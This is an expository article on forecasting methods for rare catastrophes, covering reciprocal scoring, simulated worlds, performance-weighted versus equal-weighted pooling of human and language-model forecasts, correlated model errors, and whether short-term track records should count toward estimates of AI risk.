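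If the annual risk stays constant at f, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1% per year becomes 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to extend their forecasters' 5-year estimates to 10 and 25 years. The forecasters' own estimates for those periods differed from the calculated ones by about 8 percentage points on average. Forecasters whose 5-year estimates were 10% or more usually raised them too little for the longer periods.

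Because the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. The link is tentative, since specialists did not follow the formula significantly better than generalists (p = 0.31).

When estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but consistent estimates can still be far from the truth. If someone divided every estimate of extinction risk by ten and raised the probability of survival to match, the estimates would remain consistent.

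### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and paying them according to how closely they predict the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to study a question carefully can best predict that group's median by studying the question carefully themselves.

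Answers that take no careful work can also be stable. If everyone expects everyone else to answer zero, each forecaster does best by answering zero too. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, provided everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. A forecaster with unusual knowledge may still have a reason to leave it out. For example, a biologist who knows of an obscure danger would lose money by raising her estimate if the other group had never heard of the danger.

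Shared bias is harder to fix. The researchers' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average. If everyone's information makes a risk look a tenth of its true size, the groups can predict each other's estimates perfectly and collect their prizes, even though those estimates are far too low.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, with prizes awarded for accuracy, for closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, or by lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the closeness group and −0.34 in the lottery group. On another measure, which used the full range of each person's forecast, the accuracy group did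 slightly better than the closeness group (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that the method motivates people, but the experiment differed from a catastrophe tournament because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes. The participants were therefore predicting people whose rewards depended on the outcome. On questions that will never resolve, the two groups can be rewarded only for predicting each other.

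The researchers' second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that a government never adopts. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

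They were much less accurate about deaths without any sudden change in policy. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, but the actual total was nearly 379,000. For 2021, they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters were careful and agreed with one another, yet they shared a large error even over a year and a half.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about 2050 and 2100, scoring participants on how well they predicted others' forecasts. According to Hadshar, participants who did this better tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top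 fifth was only five people.

These results are weak evidence for the lower estimates. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Their scores may therefore reflect familiarity with their colleagues rather than a better understanding of AI.

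Predicting other people's views can still be a useful test of whether someone understands the debate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes similar measures for judging which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful.

### Models trained only on old text

Developers can train a language model only on text from before a past date, such as 1930, and then ask it to forecast the following decades, a test no living person can take. Researchers could immediately score its forecasts for 25 or 50 years ahead, on far more questions than Tetlock and colleagues had.

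As in a backtest, outcomes can leak into the model, for example through a modern preface to an old book. The model's information may also end earlier than its official cutoff, because people keep writing about a year long after it is over. A user of one model with a 1930 cutoff reported that it lacked information about the Great Depression and discussed European politics as if it were about 1900. If its information generally ended around 1900, its forecasts for 1950 would effectively be made 50 years ahead instead of 20.

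The choice of questions can introduce hindsight too. People who know about the Second World War are likely to ask a model trained only on text from before 1930 about Germany and Poland, and less likely to ask about wars that never happened. Researchers could reduce this bias by generating the questions from old newspapers. The model would also have much less text to learn from than a current one, which might explain some of its errors.

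Such models could show how quickly accuracy and calibration decline over several decades, but they couldn't directly test estimates of the largest catastrophes, because no event since 1930 has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

Researchers can't rerun real history, but they can run a simulated one many times. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players develop rival nations. Researchers can save a game, replay it from the same point and count how often a particular nation collapses. If it collapses in 100 of 10,000 runs, its risk was about 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a forecast of 1% was accurate and one of 5% was too high. Researchers can even check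 forecasts that every nation in the game will die out, because they will still be there to record the result.

They can also change one detail of the saved game and measure its effect. Ordinary conditional forecasts can't isolate effects this way. Karger and colleagues give the example of a government that is more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still expect more deaths if the government requires masks.

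Tetlock and colleagues also recommend simulations, such as those of battlefields and financial markets, because they provide quick feedback. Forecasters could use them to learn to distinguish systems in which shocks fade from those in which shocks grow and occasionally cause enormous damage.

The main uncertainty is whether skill in a game carries over to the real world. Freeciv has fixed rules, while people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what the rules are, such as whether advanced systems would resist being switched off. A good result would show that a model can estimate small risks in a system it understands. A bad result might be more informative, because a model that confuses 1% with 5% in a game with known rules is unlikely to do better where nobody knows the rules.

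## Does weighting forecasters by past performance improve a combined forecast?

Equal weighting gives every person or model the same influence on the combined forecast, while performance weighting gives more to those with better past scores. If we knew exactly how accurate each forecaster was and how their errors were related, the best weights could never do worse than equal ones. In practice we have to estimate both from a limited record, and mistakes in the estimates can cancel the benefit. Performance weighting tends to help when forecasters differ a lot in skill and have answered enough scored questions.

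### Linear and log-odds pools

The user also has to choose what to average. A linear pool averages the probabilities, and a log-odds pool averages their logits:

Linear pool: p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Log-odds pool: logit(p) = Σ wᵢ · logit(pᵢ)

The weights wᵢ normally add up to 1. With equal weights, forecasts of 60% and 80% combine to 70% in a linear pool and 71% in a log-odds pool. The difference is much larger for small probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to about 5% in a linear pool and 1% in a log-odds pool. Giving the lower forecast twice the weight of the higher one lowers the linear pool's result only to 3.4%, so the choice of pool matters more here than the weights.

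### The best weights for two forecasters

Suppose two economists forecast inflation, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, which is their correlation multiplied by √(v₁v₂). If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V = w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

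w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The table applies this to variances of 1 and 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 and −0.35 | 0.96 | 1.18 |

The better economist's forecast alone has an error variance of 1. When the two economists' errors are uncorrelated, an equal average reduces the variance to 0.625, and the best weights reduce it only a little further. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weighted average is hardly better than the better economist alone, and the equal average is worse. When the correlation is above about 0.82, the worse economist gets a negative weight. The formula then uses the gap between the two forecasts to estimate the error they share, which works only if the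 correlation is known precisely.

### Why estimated weights can lose the gain

A wrong weight raises the variance by its squared distance from the best weight, multiplied by v₁ + v₂ − 2c. If the user estimates the weight by least squares from N past questions, the average increase is about V/N, where V is the variance with the best weights. In the uncorrelated example, the increase is about 0.60/N, and the best weights would lower the variance by 0.025 compared with equal weights, so the user needs about 24 questions for the estimated weights to match equal weights. With ten questions, the estimated weights give a variance of about 0.66, worse than the 0.625 from equal weights. The increase also grows with the number of forecasters, because each one adds another weight to estimate.

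At a correlation of 0.8, the possible gain is larger and about nine questions are enough. Performance weighting is therefore most useful when forecasters tend to err in the same direction but some make much larger errors than others.

Weighting forecasts of yes-or-no events requires far longer track records, because luck affects every outcome. Suppose two forecasters typically miss the true probabilities by 10 and 12 percentage points, with unrelated errors, and even someone who knew the true probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.15. The best weights are still about 0.6 and 0.4, because luck affects both forecasters equally. But these weights improve the Brier score by only about 0.0002 over equal weights, and it would take about 790 questions to estimate them well enough to match equal weights.

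This helps explain what economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Bates and Granger published the formula for the best weights in 1969, but in many economic data sets the estimated weights have done no better than a simple average.

A compromise is to use weights partway between equal weights and the estimated ones. In the ten-question example, weights halfway between the two give a variance of about 0.62, which is slightly lower than with equal weights and clearly lower than with the estimated weights.

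### Cooke's classical model

Much of the evidence for performance weighting comes from the classical model, a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Experts usually estimate quantities, and for each one they give a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

The analyst also asks seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200.

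Each expert's answers to the seed questions receive two scores. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. Such an expert would have three or more of ten true values fall outside their 90% ranges about 7% of the time, but seven or more only about once in 100,000 times. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of 10,000 within one panel, while information scores differ much less, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

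Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. The theory requires a cut-off so that experts score best in the long run by answering honestly, but it does not specify its level. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the usual solution of choosing the level that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

A fair test sets the weights using some questions and scores the combined forecast on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split.

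Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this favorable would occur about once in 1,500 times. On new questions, the combined forecast typically scored 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. The ratio was 3.36 when Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so much of that apparent benefit did not carry over to new questions.

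Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, which outweighed a slightly lower average calibration score (0.43 versus 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5). Someone who cares only that 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has little reason to prefer performance weights.

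The weights helped less with best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool's median, and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool's median. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12%, and the rest of the improvement came from combining whole distributions instead of medians. In the salmonella example, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200. The error comparison also seems to have used the same seed questions to set and test the weights.

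These results do not carry over directly to Brier scores. Cooke describes two experts who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a forecast above 50%, it always rains, and when the forecast is below 50%, it never does. The second has the better Brier score (0.083 against 0.168, where lower is better), but the classical model would give nearly all the weight to the first. Cooke regards this as a reason not to weight experts by Brier score. A user who wants to know which days it will rain would prefer the second expert, whose probabilities are easy to recalibrate.

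Weights based on so few questions can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received a nonzero weight in at least one of the 560 groups, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Leaving out a different three questions could therefore change whether the combined forecast ignored an expert or relied on that expert alone.

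### Clemen's objection and the reply

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether performance weights help on questions other than the seed questions used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used the weighted forecast to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least that well 21% of the time.

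Cooke replied with 13 studies that had at least 16 seed questions each. He split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of 20 or more wins by chance at 0.0012, but the correct figure is 0.0047; 0.0012 is the probability of 21 or more. The two comparisons from each study also involve the same experts, so they aren't independent. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Counted by study, the probability of doing at least this well by chance is about 0.03. The result still favors performance weighting, but less strongly than Cooke claimed.

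Cooke also argues that removing questions one at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have equally good records, so their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast rises to 68% for heads, leaving only 32% for the tail we removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift toward the expert who did worse on the removed toss.

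The coin example depends on an exactly even split. With eight heads and two tails, the same test would make the weights look better than they are. Such errors cancel out across random samples if the score is a simple average over questions. The classical model's calibration score is computed from a whole set of answers together, so the objection may still apply to it, but the example does not prove this.

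Other researchers' tests had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 older studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions and found that performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies.

Weighting experts by their records cannot help if those records are only luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they were by randomly exchanging answers among the experts on each panel, 1,000 times per study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. This shows that experts on many panels do differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues also conclude that equal weighting cannot be as good as performance weighting, which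 goes too far, because the differences may be too small for ten seed questions to identify the better experts.

### Weighting people by what they add to the crowd

A good record may mean only that a forecaster agrees with everyone else on easy questions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much each person improves the group. Their crowd score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 − Brier score). A person's contribution is the average difference between the crowd's score with that person and without:

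Contribution of person j = average of (Sᵢ − Sᵢ without j) over the questions i that j answered

People with a negative contribution get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose four people give an event an 80% chance and a fifth gives it 40%. The fifth forecast lowers the average from 80% to 72%. If the event doesn't happen, this raises the crowd's score from 36 to 48, so the fifth person's contribution is about +12. If the event happens, the score falls from 96 to 92, and the contribution is about −4. A dissenting forecaster gains weight only by being right often enough, which in cases like this one means that the event happens less than about three-quarters of the time.

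Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast current events, analyzing the 420 who had answered at least ten questions. They report that contribution weights performed better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own past scores. They found the same with economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank over 53 quarters. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

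Contribution weights don't always beat a simple average. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) compared several methods on data from M5, a competition to forecast retail sales. The table shows the errors of combinations of five forecasters at four levels of aggregation, from total sales downwards.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
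|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 677 | 574 | 241 | 331 |
| Contribution weights | 732 | 566 | 231 | 349 |
| Weights learned by machine-learning regression | 2,930 | 1,604 | 765 | 1,135 |
| Regularized weights | 659 | 544 | 223 | 275 |

Contribution weights beat the simple average at two of the four levels and did worse at the other two. The learned regression's errors were two to five times as large as the simple average's. The regularized method had the lowest error at all four levels. Regularization keeps estimated weights from becoming extreme, much like going only halfway in the earlier example.

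### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that coined the term "superforecaster", won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran over several years from 2011. Its method gave more weight to people with better past scores and to those who updated their forecasts more often, then extremized the weighted average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Update frequency is useful because researchers can observe it before any question resolves.

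The Good Judgment Project's success does not show how much the weights contributed, because the project also trained forecasters and put some of them in teams. Slides from the project report that contribution weights did better than weights based on individual scores, and that they worked best with trained forecasters or teams. In 50 simulated runs, 15 forecasters selected using 40 practice questions scored 94 out of 100 and reduced costs by 46%.

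### Equal and learned weights for language models

Early work on combining language models used equal weights. Schoenegger and others (2024) found that the median forecast of twelve models, which they called a "silicon crowd", was about as accurate as a human crowd's. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, points out that the study had only about 30 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference. Several of those models were no better than chance, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

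In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared equal and learned weights on ForecastBench. They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared sub-questions. Within each group, they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether pairs of the others could match it. They learned the weights on half the sub-questions and tested them on the other half.

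| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learned weights did better in both pools, but most pairs still did worse than the best single model. The abstract emphasizes that at least one pair with learned linear weights matched the best single model in 11 of the 16 groups. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test scores to identify the successful pairs.

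As well as weighting the models, the learned linear pool can lower or raise every forecast, because its two coefficients don't have to add up to 1. With coefficients of 0.4 each, for example, forecasts of 30% and 50% combine to 32% instead of their average, 40%. Lowering forecasts helps if the models overestimate how often events happen. The log-odds version can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%, which may be why it gained much less. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual models does not generally explain their results, but some of the 28% probably reflects this kind of correction.

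The random split also makes the test easier, because parts of the same question could fall into both halves and events happened at about the same rate in each. Recalibration methods that worked under similar conditions failed on Kalshi, where the base rate was different. A stronger test would be to learn the weights from one year's questions and apply them to the next year's.

Adding more models hardly helped. With learned linear weights, at least one combination matched the best model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with either four or five. Peng and colleagues also describe tests by Douven with fifteen models, in which learned methods beat both the individual models and the standard pools. Disagreement between the models was an important source of that gain.

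Resolving disagreements between forecasts may work better than weighting the forecasts by past performance. *AIA Forecaster* found that averaging ten forecasts was much more accurate than using one, but that a median or trimmed mean gave no meaningful further improvement. Accuracy improved substantially when another model call, acting as a supervisor, tried to resolve the differences between the forecasts. A supervisor can discover that one forecast relies on an outdated article, which past scores would not reveal.

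Some companies apply performance weighting to their sources. The Hindustan Times reports that Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records to decide which ones to use in its forecasts. This could exclude pundits who are consistently wrong. But pundits rarely state probabilities, and few make enough checkable predictions to separate skill from luck.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

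Pooling helps less when models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmark questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, unrelated and evenly spread errors would match 33% of the time. Agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and also higher for more accurate models.

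That last result limits what a user can gain by combining only the strongest models. Aitchison and colleagues, as summarized by Peng and colleagues, found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker but less similar model can add more to the combination. Likewise, in the formula for two forecasters, lower correlation increases the best weight for the weaker one.

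In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models also made some of the same errors, both with high confidence.

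These tests used questions with known answers, where models can share a misconception from their training data. In forecasting, errors can also look correlated because every forecast is scored against the same chance outcome. If an event with a 90% chance doesn't happen, every good forecaster will be wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. A better measure for forecasting would compare how far each model's forecast is from the best available estimate, but researchers rarely know what that estimate is.

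### Mixing model forecasts with human ones

People may have information that models lack, so combining their forecasts could be more accurate than using either alone. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested this with four models and market prices. The scores below are for the final stage of each question.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| Median of four models | 0.215 |
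| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The mixture did better as it gave more weight to the market, and the market alone did best. The earlier variance formula also applies to Brier scores if c is the average product of the two forecasters' errors. The half-and-half score implies that c is about 0.18, which makes the best weight for the models slightly below zero. The models were less accurate than the market, and their errors were too similar to the market's for them to improve the combined forecast.

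*ForecastGym* took the one-fifth weight from a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, in which a mixture of a model and a human crowd was more accurate than either alone. The benefit of mixing depends on the model and the crowd. It may also shrink as models improve, because more accurate models tend to agree more with human crowds, according to work by Jeddi and others that Peng and colleagues cite. A model whose forecast already uses the market price adds even less, because mixing its forecast with the market's would count the price twice.

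Human forecasters can also use a model's forecast without applying a formula. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster. He can ignore its forecast when he has information the model lacks, which a fixed weight would not allow, but he may also ignore the forecast when it is right.

### When to select a few forecasters

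Selecting a few forecasters and averaging their forecasts equally is a simple form of performance weighting. The user has to identify a good group but doesn't need to estimate how much better each member is.

The benefit depends on how similar the forecasters' errors are. If n forecasters each have an error variance of v and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for the effective number of estimates gives their average a variance of

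v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each forecaster's error has variance v and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 50 forecasters has an error variance of 0.51v and the average of five has 0.60v. Using only the best five then improves the forecast if their individual error variance is more than 15% lower than the group's. If the errors were uncorrelated, the two averages would have variances of 0.02v and 0.20v, and the best five would need an individual variance more than 90% lower. Leaving out most forecasters therefore loses less accuracy when their errors are more strongly correlated.

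Studies of people and models fit this pattern. According to Colson and Cooke, the Good Judgment Project in effect gave 98% of its participants no weight when it selected superforecasters. In the 49 studies by Cooke and colleagues, performance weighting typically doubled the combined forecast's score when it gave all the weight to the best expert, and raised it by 40% in the other studies. In Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots was far behind.

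Selecting forecasters by past performance works badly when there are many of them and their records are short, because those at the top are then mostly lucky. If 3,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three would get all ten right, and their next forecasts would be no better than anyone else's. Averaging the forecasts of several top performers does not help if all of them were lucky. It is safer to select forecasters on one set of questions and check that they also do better on another before relying on them.

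## Should a record on ordinary questions count on catastrophe questions?

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and the first has the better record on elections, wars and prices. Giving the first forecaster more weight lowers the combined estimate, so the estimated risk depends partly on the choice of weights. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), methods based on track records can substantially improve accuracy, but extending them to long-term questions remains an open problem.

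### The case for using the record

A forecaster's record is the only part of their judgment that has been tested against outcomes. People with impressive credentials or persuasive arguments can still make bad forecasts, and an outsider may be unable to tell which of two detailed arguments about AI is better. If the person making one of those arguments has often given 90% to events that did not happen, that is at least some evidence for giving their estimate less weight.

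Forecasting skill also seems to carry over to somewhat longer periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably from 300 days away as regular forecasters could from 60. But the end of the century is about 90 times as far away as 300 days.

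Equal weighting counts untested opinions as much as those of forecasters with good records, so it isn't neutral either. Suppose three forecasters with good records give a catastrophe a 1% chance and seven people with no record give it 10%. The equally weighted average is 7.3%, and 7 of those 7.3 percentage points come from the people with no record.

### Habits that may fail over decades

Nuño Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people may learn habits from short-term questions that mislead them on long-term ones. Expecting slower change than most people do works well over a few months but may work badly over decades. Forecasters may also struggle to correct such a habit, because they can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from.

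The AI-risk skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project seem to have relied on an assumption of this kind. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, and the group's median final probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned experts. The institute reports that the skeptics were somewhat anchored on the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Ordinary questions often test the first idea but hardly ever test the second, so a good record on them cannot show which is the better guide to a world with AI far more capable than people.

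Catastrophe questions may also need more research than ordinary ones. Sempere points out that most forecasters are hobbyists and that platforms such as Metaculus have rewarded them for answering many questions, which leaves little time for each. A lack of time does not explain the low estimates in the 2023 project, where the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

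People with good records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Sempere, expects more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the Institute's tournament did. Trusting people with good records would not settle which group to follow.

For language models, the gap between tested questions and catastrophe questions is probably wider. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-term topics with plenty of data, where models have an advantage. Any new test has this problem, because its long-term questions resolve last.

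Catastrophe questions would also lack the market prices that help models on ForecastBench. No market can price human extinction as informatively, because nobody could collect the winnings. The more relevant record is therefore that of bare models without prices, which Dominus found did barely better than always forecasting 50%.

### A record without catastrophes favors near-zero forecasts

Sempere gives the example of a world where a large catastrophe, such as a global pandemic, has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the average wait for one is 50 years. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, because the first gets a Brier penalty of zero each year and the second gets 0.0004. The chance of going 34 years without a catastrophe is about 50%, so the worse forecaster could easily have the better record for a whole career.

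When the catastrophe happens, their ranking reverses. The forecaster who said 0% gets a penalty of 1 that year, and the one who said 2% gets 0.9604. If it happens in the 50th year, their total penalties are 1 and 0.98. The gap is infinite under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for 0%. But people need the weights before the catastrophe, when the record still favors the forecaster who said 0%.

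After 49 quiet years, the false lead totals only 0.0196, about half the penalty for a single 80% forecast of an event that happens. In a record with hundreds of ordinary questions, this would hardly affect the weights. The bias matters more if much of the record consists of questions about unlikely events that did not occur.

Including many unrelated rare events would reduce the bias, because some of them would happen. With 50 independent risks a year, each with a 2% chance of happening, the forecaster who always says 0% would have a 36% chance of still being ahead after one year and about a 6% chance after six. Such a record would still provide little evidence about which local disasters could grow into global ones.

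### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct evidence on both sides, because the same people answered short-term questions and estimated the risk of extinction. By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

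Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the differences were not statistically significant. This supports the claim that forecasting skill carries over between subjects, since superforecasters matched specialists in several fields, but it gives no reason to weight either group above the other.

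A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile. Expertise or a good record was therefore useful for deciding whose forecasts to include. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the groups.

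Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, whether from AI or from other causes. Weighting these participants by their short-term records would therefore probably have changed the combined estimate very little. This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to catastrophe questions, because nobody knows which risk estimates are right.

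The true correlation may be larger than the measured one, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. If luck caused half the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

The results also contain an example of the bias Sempere describes. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. If the no-change rule had been on the panel, performance weighting would have given it at least as much influence as a typical participant, even though it assigns human extinction a probability of zero.

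### Underestimates of AI progress

The groups tied in the tournament overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. MATH consists of competition math problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
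| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts made the larger errors on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

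In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The AI questions are closer in subject to an AI catastrophe, so they provide some reason to trust the experts more on that risk, although they measure what AI can do and not how much harm it will cause.

An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on two of the same tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the actual scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind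 underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* instead concludes that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different experts, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* also discusses a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. A score at the 50th percentile would have matched his median exactly.

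Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

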